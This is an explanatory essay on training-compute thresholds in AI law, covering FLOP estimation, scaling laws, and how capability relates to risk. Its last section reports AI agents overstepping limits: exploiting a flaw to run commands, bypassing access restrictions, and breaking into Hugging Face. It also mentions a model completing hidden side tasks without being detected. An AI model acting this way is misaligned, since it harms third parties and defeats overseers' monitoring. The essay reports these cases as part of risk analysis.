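# Training compute as a measure of AI risk, and the comparison of AI with the internet and other foundational technologies

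## What is training compute, and why would a law measure it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several governments have written it into law to identify the models that need official attention. They set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a law attaches duties to a model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on the developers of models above 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. A 2023 United States executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump later revoked the order. California now has a law with its own threshold.

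Laws measure training compute on the theory that more computation produces a more capable model, and that a more capable model can do more harm. Critics dispute both claims. Many also compare AI with the internet, a general-purpose technology (one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions). The United States regulated the internet lightly in its early years, and these critics argue that it should treat AI the same way. Supporters of regulation draw the opposite lesson from the same history.

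### What training does

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure called the architecture. At the start of training, the parameters are more or less random and the model's output is noise. Training then repeats a short cycle. In the forward pass, the computer runs a piece of text through the model to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one) and compares each prediction with the token that actually came next. In the backward pass, it works back through the model to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns the structure of language and a great deal about the world.

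Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication in the number format that AI chips use. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, operations per second, measures a chip's speed. The two are often confused. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip with a peak speed of 312 teraFLOP/s, or 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

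Developers train a modern model in two stages. The first is pre-training, a large run in which the model learns from a broad body of data. The second is post-training, in which developers tune the model to follow instructions, suit human preferences and improve at particular skills such as coding. Once the model is in use, every answer takes further computation, called inference compute, which is not part of training compute.

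Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators count only pre-training compute. They argue that the formulas linking compute to performance are based on pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and that outside developers fine-tune the same model so often that recounting each time would be a heavy burden. The 1% figure is now out of date for some models. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the EU's Joint Research Centre that Heim co-wrote, Erben, Negele and colleagues estimate about 1% for the fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B but about 20% for the post-training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. By the estimates that Heim and Koessler cite, post-training can also improve a model as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would. The EU's rules count both pre-training and post-training compute.

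### Two ways to calculate it

One method works from the design of the model. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP for each token. The backward pass costs twice that, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, because the computer has to calculate two sets of gradients. (A gradient measures how much the error would change if a given number changed slightly.) One set concerns the signals that pass between the model's layers, and it carries the error back to earlier layers. The other concerns the parameters themselves and determines how to adjust them. Each set takes another 2N FLOP, a breakdown that *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) also uses. The sum is 6N per token, and for a training run of D tokens the training compute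 C is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta's Llama Team, 2024). So C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the figure Meta reports.

The formula omits some of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in a text. The omitted computation grows with the length of the text, but it makes little difference for Llama, where a more detailed count by Erben and colleagues came to 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more. A larger error can arise with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. For these models, N should include only the parameters active for a given token, because using the total can greatly overstate the training compute.

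Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes 2N operations per token, a third of the compute needed to train on that token. Total inference compute therefore overtakes pre-training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on, which is about 47 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude for systems with hundreds of millions of users.

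The other method works from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. It is typically between 20% and 60% for language models, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and some calculations cannot start until others finish. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each sustaining about 400 teraFLOP/s out of a peak near 990, a utilisation of about 41%. Together, the chips performed about 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second, and would need about 67 days at that rate to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is plausible, since runs of this size usually last two to four months. At the same utilisation, the A100 in Heim and Koessler's example would perform less than 0.8 × 10^20 FLOP in its week.

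The methods do not always agree so well. For 23 models whose developers disclosed enough to try both, Erben and colleagues report an average difference of 1.4 times. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, accepts either method if the developer judges the estimate accurate to within 30%, which is tighter than that average gap. An error of this size matters little when thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but it could determine which side of a threshold a model falls on if the model is close to it.

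### What a power of ten means

Each step up in the exponent multiplies the amount by ten. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) as 2 × 10^21 FLOP and that of GPT-4 (2023) as 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a 10,000-fold increase in four years.

The table below shows what the steps mean for a cluster like Meta's, with 16,384 H100 chips running at 400 teraFLOP/s each. It uses Heim and Koessler's assumed rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour.

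| Training compute | Time on the cluster | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | under 2 days | $1.25 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 18 days | $12.5 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 177 days | $125 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | nearly 5 years | $1.25 billion |

Heim and Koessler give lower costs, $7 million for 10^25 and $70 million for 10^26. They call their rental price "rather optimistic", and their figures imply about 700 teraFLOP/s per chip, well above what Meta achieved. All these estimates cover only the final training run. In an older study of frontier models, Epoch AI found that research staff made up 29–49% of development cost. The most expensive run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to Epoch AI estimates that Poleg charts up to July 2026 in *The price of the frontier*.

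### From compute to scrutiny

Heim and Koessler set out a chain of inferences that links training compute, which is not dangerous in itself, to a case for government scrutiny. More training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the data. Researchers have fitted formulas called scaling laws to this relation. A model with lower loss tends to do better at practical tasks, and a more capable model can also do more harm. Criminals as well as defenders can use its skill at automated hacking, and it might pursue aims that its developers never intended. People will also use it more widely and rely on it more, so its failures will matter more. If the potential harm is large enough, it justifies scrutiny by the government. This last step is a judgement about what governments ought to do, while the earlier steps can be tested against evidence.

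Uncertainty builds up along such a chain. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation was 0.8 between compute and loss, between loss and capability, and between capability and harm, and that nothing else connected compute to harm. In the simplest linear model, the correlation between compute and harm would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Heim and Koessler give no such numbers, but they also argue that because none of the correlations is perfect, compute is "a very crude proxy for risk", where a proxy is something people measure in place of a quantity that is harder to measure.

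Training compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do, but Belfield defends using it because testing the model itself can come too late. Developers and governments often discover a model's capabilities only after training, or even after release, and by then someone may have stolen the model or caused serious harm with it.

By contrast, a developer can estimate compute before the run starts by putting the planned number of parameters and tokens into the first formula, and at these prices it has good reason to do so. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically be sure, one to three weeks before the final pre-training run, that it would cross a threshold. A government that knows this can ask for strong security during the run, although there is no finished model to examine yet.

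Heim and Koessler claim several other practical advantages. Compute is a single number that is easy to calculate, whereas data quality has many dimensions and capability tests soon go out of date. Outsiders can also check it. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can confirm a total without seeing the customer's data or model design. However, Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the EU's Act gives regulators any right to such records. This kind of check also depends on the developer using a cloud company, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on its own clusters.

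Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game. A developer might hold down its model's score on a particular test to escape a rule, but cutting compute produces a weaker model, at least for a given architecture and training algorithm. Better algorithms deliver the same capability with fewer operations. Heim and Koessler class this as ordinary progress rather than evasion, which is fair to developers, but a regulator still faces an equally capable model below the compute threshold.

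Finally, compute tracks cost, so a threshold set at tens of millions of dollars' worth of compute exempts universities, start-ups and most small firms. Belfield argues that for the companies it does cover, compliance would cost a small fraction of what they spend on development. This protection for smaller developers weakens as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the amount of computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the price of a 10^26-operation training run falls by 90% in about seven years.

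### An initial filter

Heim and Koessler propose using training compute as an initial filter, an inexpensive first test that selects models for closer examination but does not determine what safeguards they need. They argue that a crude measure should trigger duties that are less costly and less final, and that heavier duties should wait for a more precise measure. A developer whose model crossed a compute threshold would have to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. The safeguards would then depend on the results, for instance on whether the model had reached a capability threshold, a trigger based on what a model can do in tests. A few precautions could apply from the outset, provided that the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary.

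On this view, most AI rules should not refer to compute. Discrimination by hiring software depends largely on how employers use it, and a model of any size can infringe copyright or violate privacy.

The design works well when a harmless model is above the threshold, since its developer has to do little more than some reporting and testing. It does nothing about dangerous models below the threshold, because they are never tested. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and they leave these partly to other kinds of regulation. The EU's Act separately lets the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold.

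## How well does training compute predict what a model can do?

In Heim and Koessler's chain, the first link runs from compute to loss, and the second from loss to what a model can do. Researchers have measured the first link since 2020 and found it very regular. The second is less regular, and training methods that developers adopted in 2024 have made it even less so.

### From compute to error

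In 2020, a group at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan trained language models of many sizes, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, and compared their losses. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reports that loss follows a power law, with each tenfold increase in training compute cutting it by about 11%. The paper also advises developers to use most of any extra compute for a larger model and relatively little for more text.

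That advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that a model and its training text should grow in roughly equal proportion. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about the same compute, but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5% and Gopher 60%.

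Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every next word a person will write. The second term is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited text. These two penalties make up the reducible error, which more compute can remove.

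According to the fitted formula, ten times the compute, spent optimally, removes about 30% of the reducible error. Training compute C is about 6ND, so a developer with a fixed budget can enlarge the model (N) only by training it on less text (D). The loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β, because at that point shifting a little compute between model size and text gains nothing. If the developer keeps this balance as the budget grows, the two reducible terms, A/N^α and B/D^β, both shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the fitted values, αβ/(α+β) = (0.34 × 0.28)/0.62 ≈ 0.154, so ten times the compute multiplies each term by 10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70.

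Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later recovered much of the data from one of the paper's charts and refitted the formula. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024) reports E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. It also finds the original margins of error implausibly narrow, because DeepMind would have needed more than 600,000 training runs to justify them. The new values raise the gain from a tenfold increase in compute only slightly, to 34%, but they change the recommended model a great deal. For a budget of 10^25 FLOP, the optimum moves from about 117 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens to about 312 billion parameters and 5.3 trillion tokens.

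| Training compute | Reducible error, original values | Reducible error, corrected values |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.221 | 0.143 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.155 | 0.095 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.109 | 0.063 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0.077 | 0.042 |

These figures extrapolate far beyond the runs that Hoffmann and colleagues used for their fit, so their exact values deserve little trust. The shape of the curve matters more. Each row is about a third lower than the one above it, and the curve has no kink at 10^25, 10^26 or anywhere else. A legislature that sets a threshold therefore needs some other reason for where it puts it, such as the cost of a run or the number of developers it wants to cover. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker complains that none of the policies she examined included a reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over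 another number.

### From error to ability

Loss is easy to forecast because it averages an enormous number of small predictions, so irregularities in any one of them barely affect it. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Particular abilities were harder to predict. OpenAI describes a reasoning task on which models had been getting worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

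Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as training compute increases. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collects examples and calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On MMLU, for instance, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better. Extrapolating from the results of the smaller models would not have predicted this improvement.

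*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that such jumps often come from how researchers score the test. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time will get the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. At 70% per token it succeeds about 3% of the time, at 90% about 35%, and at 95% about 60%. The model's accuracy per token improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the jumps in GPT-3's results largely disappeared. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

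This is good evidence that models improve gradually even when their scores jump, but it is of limited use to a regulator. In many tasks the all-or-nothing score is what matters, since a program with one wrong token may not run. A regulator can use partial credit to anticipate a jump only if they have already chosen the right task to watch and know how close to perfect a model must be to succeed.

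Multiple-choice tests add a complication that partial credit does not fix. In a follow-up paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and other colleagues point out that a model's answer depends on the probability it assigns to each wrong option as well as to the right one. Two models can assign the right option the same probability and still choose different answers. A forecaster would therefore also have to predict how scale changes the probability of every wrong option.

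A model's average score across many tasks is much easier to predict from training compute than its score on a single task. Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, used weaker models to predict the scores of models with ten times the compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the more difficult BIG-Bench tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed published data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found predictable scaling only 39% of the time. Hooker notes that code generation has improved quite regularly with compute, while other skills have been erratic. Hooker also notes that many of these studies use data from fewer than 100 models.

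A government can therefore use a compute threshold to estimate roughly how good a model will be in general. But governments mostly worry about particular skills, and a threshold is a poor way to predict whether a model will have a given skill.

### Compute and broad capability

Researchers now have better measures of general capability than any single test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models that took different tests on one scale. They assign each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and fit both to the known results with the formula

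score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%, and s sets how steeply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

This fit doesn't use compute, so the relationship between compute and capability was found rather than assumed. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds roughly the same amount of capability. To measure that amount with the training method held constant, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family. On average, ten times the compute added 0.39 units on their scale. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, so a tenfold increase would cover a little over a third of that distance.

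The slope is uncertain, however. The estimate for each Llama generation uses only four models, and the gain from tenfold compute ranged from 0.28 units for Llama 3.1 to 0.46 for Llama 2. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. The published ECI uses larger numbers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On that scale, the Llama average is roughly nine points per tenfold increase in compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a higher figure from Epoch AI's work, an elasticity of about 6.5, which implies 15 points per tenfold increase.

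Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied a larger sample: 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and asked how much of the difference between models came from compute, from the release period and from the developer. Their equation is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(C) + period + developer + remainder

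where p is the score after a correction for guessing. It implies that a model scoring 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute. Among the 61 larger models from major developers the coefficient was only 0.47, and the same increase would take the score to about 62%.

Compute, period and developer together accounted for 53% of the variation in scores. Compute's own share was 32%. The remaining 47% was particular to each model. Some of that probably reflects fine-tuning that the researchers could not measure, because most of the 809 models are adaptations of 211 base models, and for many of them the researchers had only the base model's token count.

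Compute looked far more important for the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute between 77% and 88% of the performance of each period's best model to scale. Their comparison runs from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. They use a third-party estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 FLOP to train, which is hard to believe. Such a run would have cost about $5 billion at the rental price and chip speed used earlier, while Epoch AI estimates that the most expensive run up to mid-2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

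Even if GPT-4.5 used a tenth of that compute, scale would still account for about 85% of the improvement between the two models under the same equation. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without any of the third party's estimates, and scale remained the main source of gains at the frontier.

### How far models of equal compute differ

The 32% and the 85% are compatible because they describe different ranges of compute. Frontier training compute grew by a factor of hundreds or thousands over the period, enough to outweigh most other influences on what a model can do. Between two models released in the same year and trained with similar amounts of compute, those other influences often determine which is better.

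Mertens and colleagues measured how much compute efficiency varies among models from ten major developers. After adjusting for developer and release period, they found that a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much training compute to match one at the 90th percentile. On a test of difficult mathematics, the ratio was 186. Both ratios exceed the tenfold difference between the EU's compute threshold and California's.

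If the spread follows a bell curve, we can roughly estimate that a model trained with ten times the compute of another from the same developer and period would score higher on MMLU-Pro about 87% of the time. That figure rises to about 99% with a hundred times the compute, but falls to about 63% with only twice the compute, where 50% would be chance. A compute threshold can therefore reliably separate a giant model from a small one, but it doesn't reliably show which of two models near the threshold is more capable.

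Comparisons across years are even less reliable, because training methods improve. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that accuracy on two benchmarks rose with compute, but that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft's Phi-4 beat older ones trained with the same compute. Developers also increased their budgets in the same years that they improved their methods. When a study pools models from several years, it is therefore easy to attribute gains from better methods to compute, which is why the small Llama comparisons are useful.

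### Hooker's objection

Hooker argues that the relation between compute and capability is too uncertain and changes too fast for governments to base a fixed threshold on it. She cites small models that beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, Command R 35B and Gemma 27B outperform Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which has 4.5% as many parameters as BLOOM 176B, outperforms it. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, the best score by a model with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

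Hooker offers several explanations. Developers select their training data more carefully, which lets a smaller model learn as much from less text. They also tune models to follow instructions, connect them to search engines and other tools, and let them reason step by step, which improves results with little or no extra training compute. A new architecture could completely change the relation between compute and capability. Hooker doubts that any forecast based on designs from before 2012 would have held after deep neural networks for images arrived that year.

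Her examples use parameter counts, though, rather than the operation counts the laws use. Applying the 6ND formula to the developers' published token counts narrows the gap considerably.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Falcon 180B | 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
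| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2024 | 27 billion | 13 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 |

Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but used only about five times as much compute. It used less than twice as much compute as Gemma 2 27B. BLOOM, despite its size, used only about half as much as Llama 3 8B. The small models are also newer than the ones they outperform, so the comparisons mix the effect of size with that of a year or two of better methods. Llama 3 8B outperforming Falcon is still a counterexample, but with a fivefold difference in compute, that result is unsurprising given the spread that Mertens and colleagues found.

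Some small models also owe much of their ability to compute that is not counted in their training totals. Among the major developers in the same study, the smallest model to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at 10^21.4 FLOP. The first model to reach that score, Google's Flan-UL2, took 10^23.1 FLOP, about 50 times as much. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and then training the smaller model to imitate the original, a technique called distillation. The original was trained on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Including that, Minitron took more compute than Flan-UL2.

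Hooker's argument about prediction is harder to rebut than her examples. A compute threshold is supposed to mark the point where dangerous abilities become likely, but nobody has a method for finding that point in advance. She recommends adjusting the threshold each year based on the distribution of new models, and using an index that combines compute with other measures.

### Are the best models still the most heavily trained?

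Defenders of thresholds reply that it does not matter if compute misranks small models, as long as it still identifies the few most capable ones. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, concedes that smaller models sometimes win but argues that frontier language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute". It notes that GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 had similar capabilities and were trained with similar amounts of compute. In their study for the EU, Erben and colleagues similarly recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, and advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability. They also warn that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened.

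The main reason is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Developers train it to do this with reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good results. Epoch AI found that the highest score on its index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main analysis. When they added the ten they had, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor.

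Loss figures that the developers long kept secret show how this weakened the link between error and ability. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pre-training losses of the company's models and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, replied with his own company's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but points out that it does not register what reinforcement learning adds. The Japanese site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), reports the comparison for four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's capability index:

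| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. By the higher of the two estimates above, a developer would need about ten times the training compute to gain as much from scale alone. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores lower than both o1 and o3. The effect is smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

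A count of all training operations includes reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't capture. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may not add as much capability as one used for pre-training, and a single total doesn't show that difference. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that results followed an S-shaped curve as compute increased, eventually levelling off at a ceiling that depended on the training recipe.

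The claim that the best model is also the most heavily trained was therefore more accurate for models up to 2024 than for later ones. A weaker claim, that the best models are among the most heavily trained, has stayed accurate for longer, and none of the counterexamples above is a model trained with little compute that overtook the frontier. The weaker claim is hard to check for 2026 because the leading developers rarely disclose their compute. One of the few disclosures counts against relying on a high threshold. IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP.

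Pre-training still matters a great deal. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model from which its groundbreaking results in mathematics began. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Under a fixed training method, a scaling law allows such an acceleration only if compute suddenly grows much faster. Otherwise the method must have improved. Pachocki's post suggests that it did, raising the possibility of another "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" as soon as 2027. Such improvements lower a model's loss without increasing its training compute.

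## Does a more capable model pose more risk?

Even a perfect measure of what a model can do would not be enough to estimate how much harm it is likely to cause. An ability does harm only if somebody misuses it, if people rely on it and it fails, or if the model acts against its developer's intentions. Heim and Koessler expect risk to rise with capability, but they also call risk "highly contextual". Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support both points.

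### How ability turns into harm

Many abilities are dual-use, meaning they serve harmful ends as well as good ones. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, and these testers need much the same skills as criminal hackers. A more capable model can help with a wider range of both honest work and crime.

Better models also attract more users and more important work, so their failures can affect more people. But a better model may fail less often. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that accuracy and resistance to manipulation tend to improve with capability, and that nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger. If a new model made half as many errors per task as its predecessor, but people gave it ten times as many tasks, it would make five times as many errors in total.

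Some kinds of failure can increase while others decline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model yet on an external test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. But when answering factual questions from memory, it gave more wrong answers than its predecessor, as well as more right ones, because it declined fewer questions.

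A model can also cause harm that nobody asked for. Developers now let models run commands, browse websites and work for long periods with little supervision. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. A more serious case was the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

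Capability limits the harm a model can do, since a model that cannot find a software flaw cannot exploit one, but it does not determine whether the model will try. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Claude Sonnet 5 and the older Mythos 5. Capability can also make bad behaviour harder to catch. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" rather than "very low", mainly because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

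### What else determines the risk

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, or trained parameters, so their training compute and underlying ability are the same. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to the public with safeguards that block high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity. It gives direct access to Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, only to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic split its previous model in the same way, and at first gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. A criminal with a stolen Mythos account could do more damage than one with an ordinary Fable account, but both products fall on the same side of any compute threshold.

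Training compute also doesn't measure how developers distribute a model or how many people use it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, lists downstream impact, measured in users, alongside computational cost as a possible basis for thresholds. It calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises policymakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as the threshold's value.

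Publishing a model's weights makes a particularly large difference to its risk. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests, close accounts and improve the safeguards. It can't control downloaded copies this way, and the people who have them can retrain them to stop refusing harmful requests.

The risk a model poses also depends on its tools, which can be added after training without increasing its training compute. A chatbot can only give advice, while a model with access to a command line can carry it out. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, of whom 159 had used language models for that work in the past year. More than half of those users relied mainly on general coding agents, which can execute commands, and fewer than 9% relied mainly on a chat interface.

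Finally, risk depends on the people who might attack and on the defences they face. Heim and Koessler list as factors the number, skill and willingness of malicious actors, the strength of a society's institutions, and whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. A model that finds software flaws is less dangerous if the software's owners use it first and fix the flaws. In biology, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a test of whether models can disguise such sequences from screening software while keeping them recoverable. The best of 13 open models scored 46% on average. Better screening would make that skill less useful without any change to the models.

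### A guarded model and an open one

Beam, the subject of that report, is a mixture-of-experts model whose weights anyone can download. It has 23.4 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Reflection then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for four weeks, which could have taken the total past the EU's threshold of 10^25. But reaching California's threshold of 10^26 would have required each chip to sustain about 3,800 teraFLOP/s for all four weeks, more than nine times the speed that Meta's older chips achieved for Llama.

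Anthropic has not disclosed the training compute of Fable 5.1. IT之家 reported that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, but Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that the Fable and Mythos models may have used more. The table's figure for Fable 5.1, 10^26 FLOP, is an assumption made for comparison. It is about 30 times Beam's pre-training compute.

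| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 FLOP (assumed) | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, plus later training |
| Weights | Held by Anthropic | Public |
| Ability in biology | Without safeguards, could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon | 52% on a virology test on which experts scored 21% |
| Safeguards | Block high-risk biology and cyber requests | Refuses 65% of high-risk biology requests |

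Suppose that someone with harmful aims asks each model a difficult virology question. If Beam's accuracy and its refusals are independent, it gives a correct answer about 18% of the time (52% accuracy × 35% of requests answered). Suppose also that Fable would be right 90% of the time but its safeguards stop 99% of such requests, so it gives a correct answer 0.9% of the time. Under these assumptions, Beam is about 20 times as likely as Fable to help, and nearly 60 times as likely if the user has first trained away its refusals.

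The figures for Fable are invented, and the ranking depends on them. If Fable's safeguards stopped fewer than about 80% of dangerous requests, it would be more likely than Beam to help. The calculation also treats every correct answer as equally harmful, but a stronger model might help with a weapon that Beam's users could not build. Fable's safeguards would do little to prevent misuse if someone stole the weights, which is a good reason to require strong security for models trained with a lot of compute.

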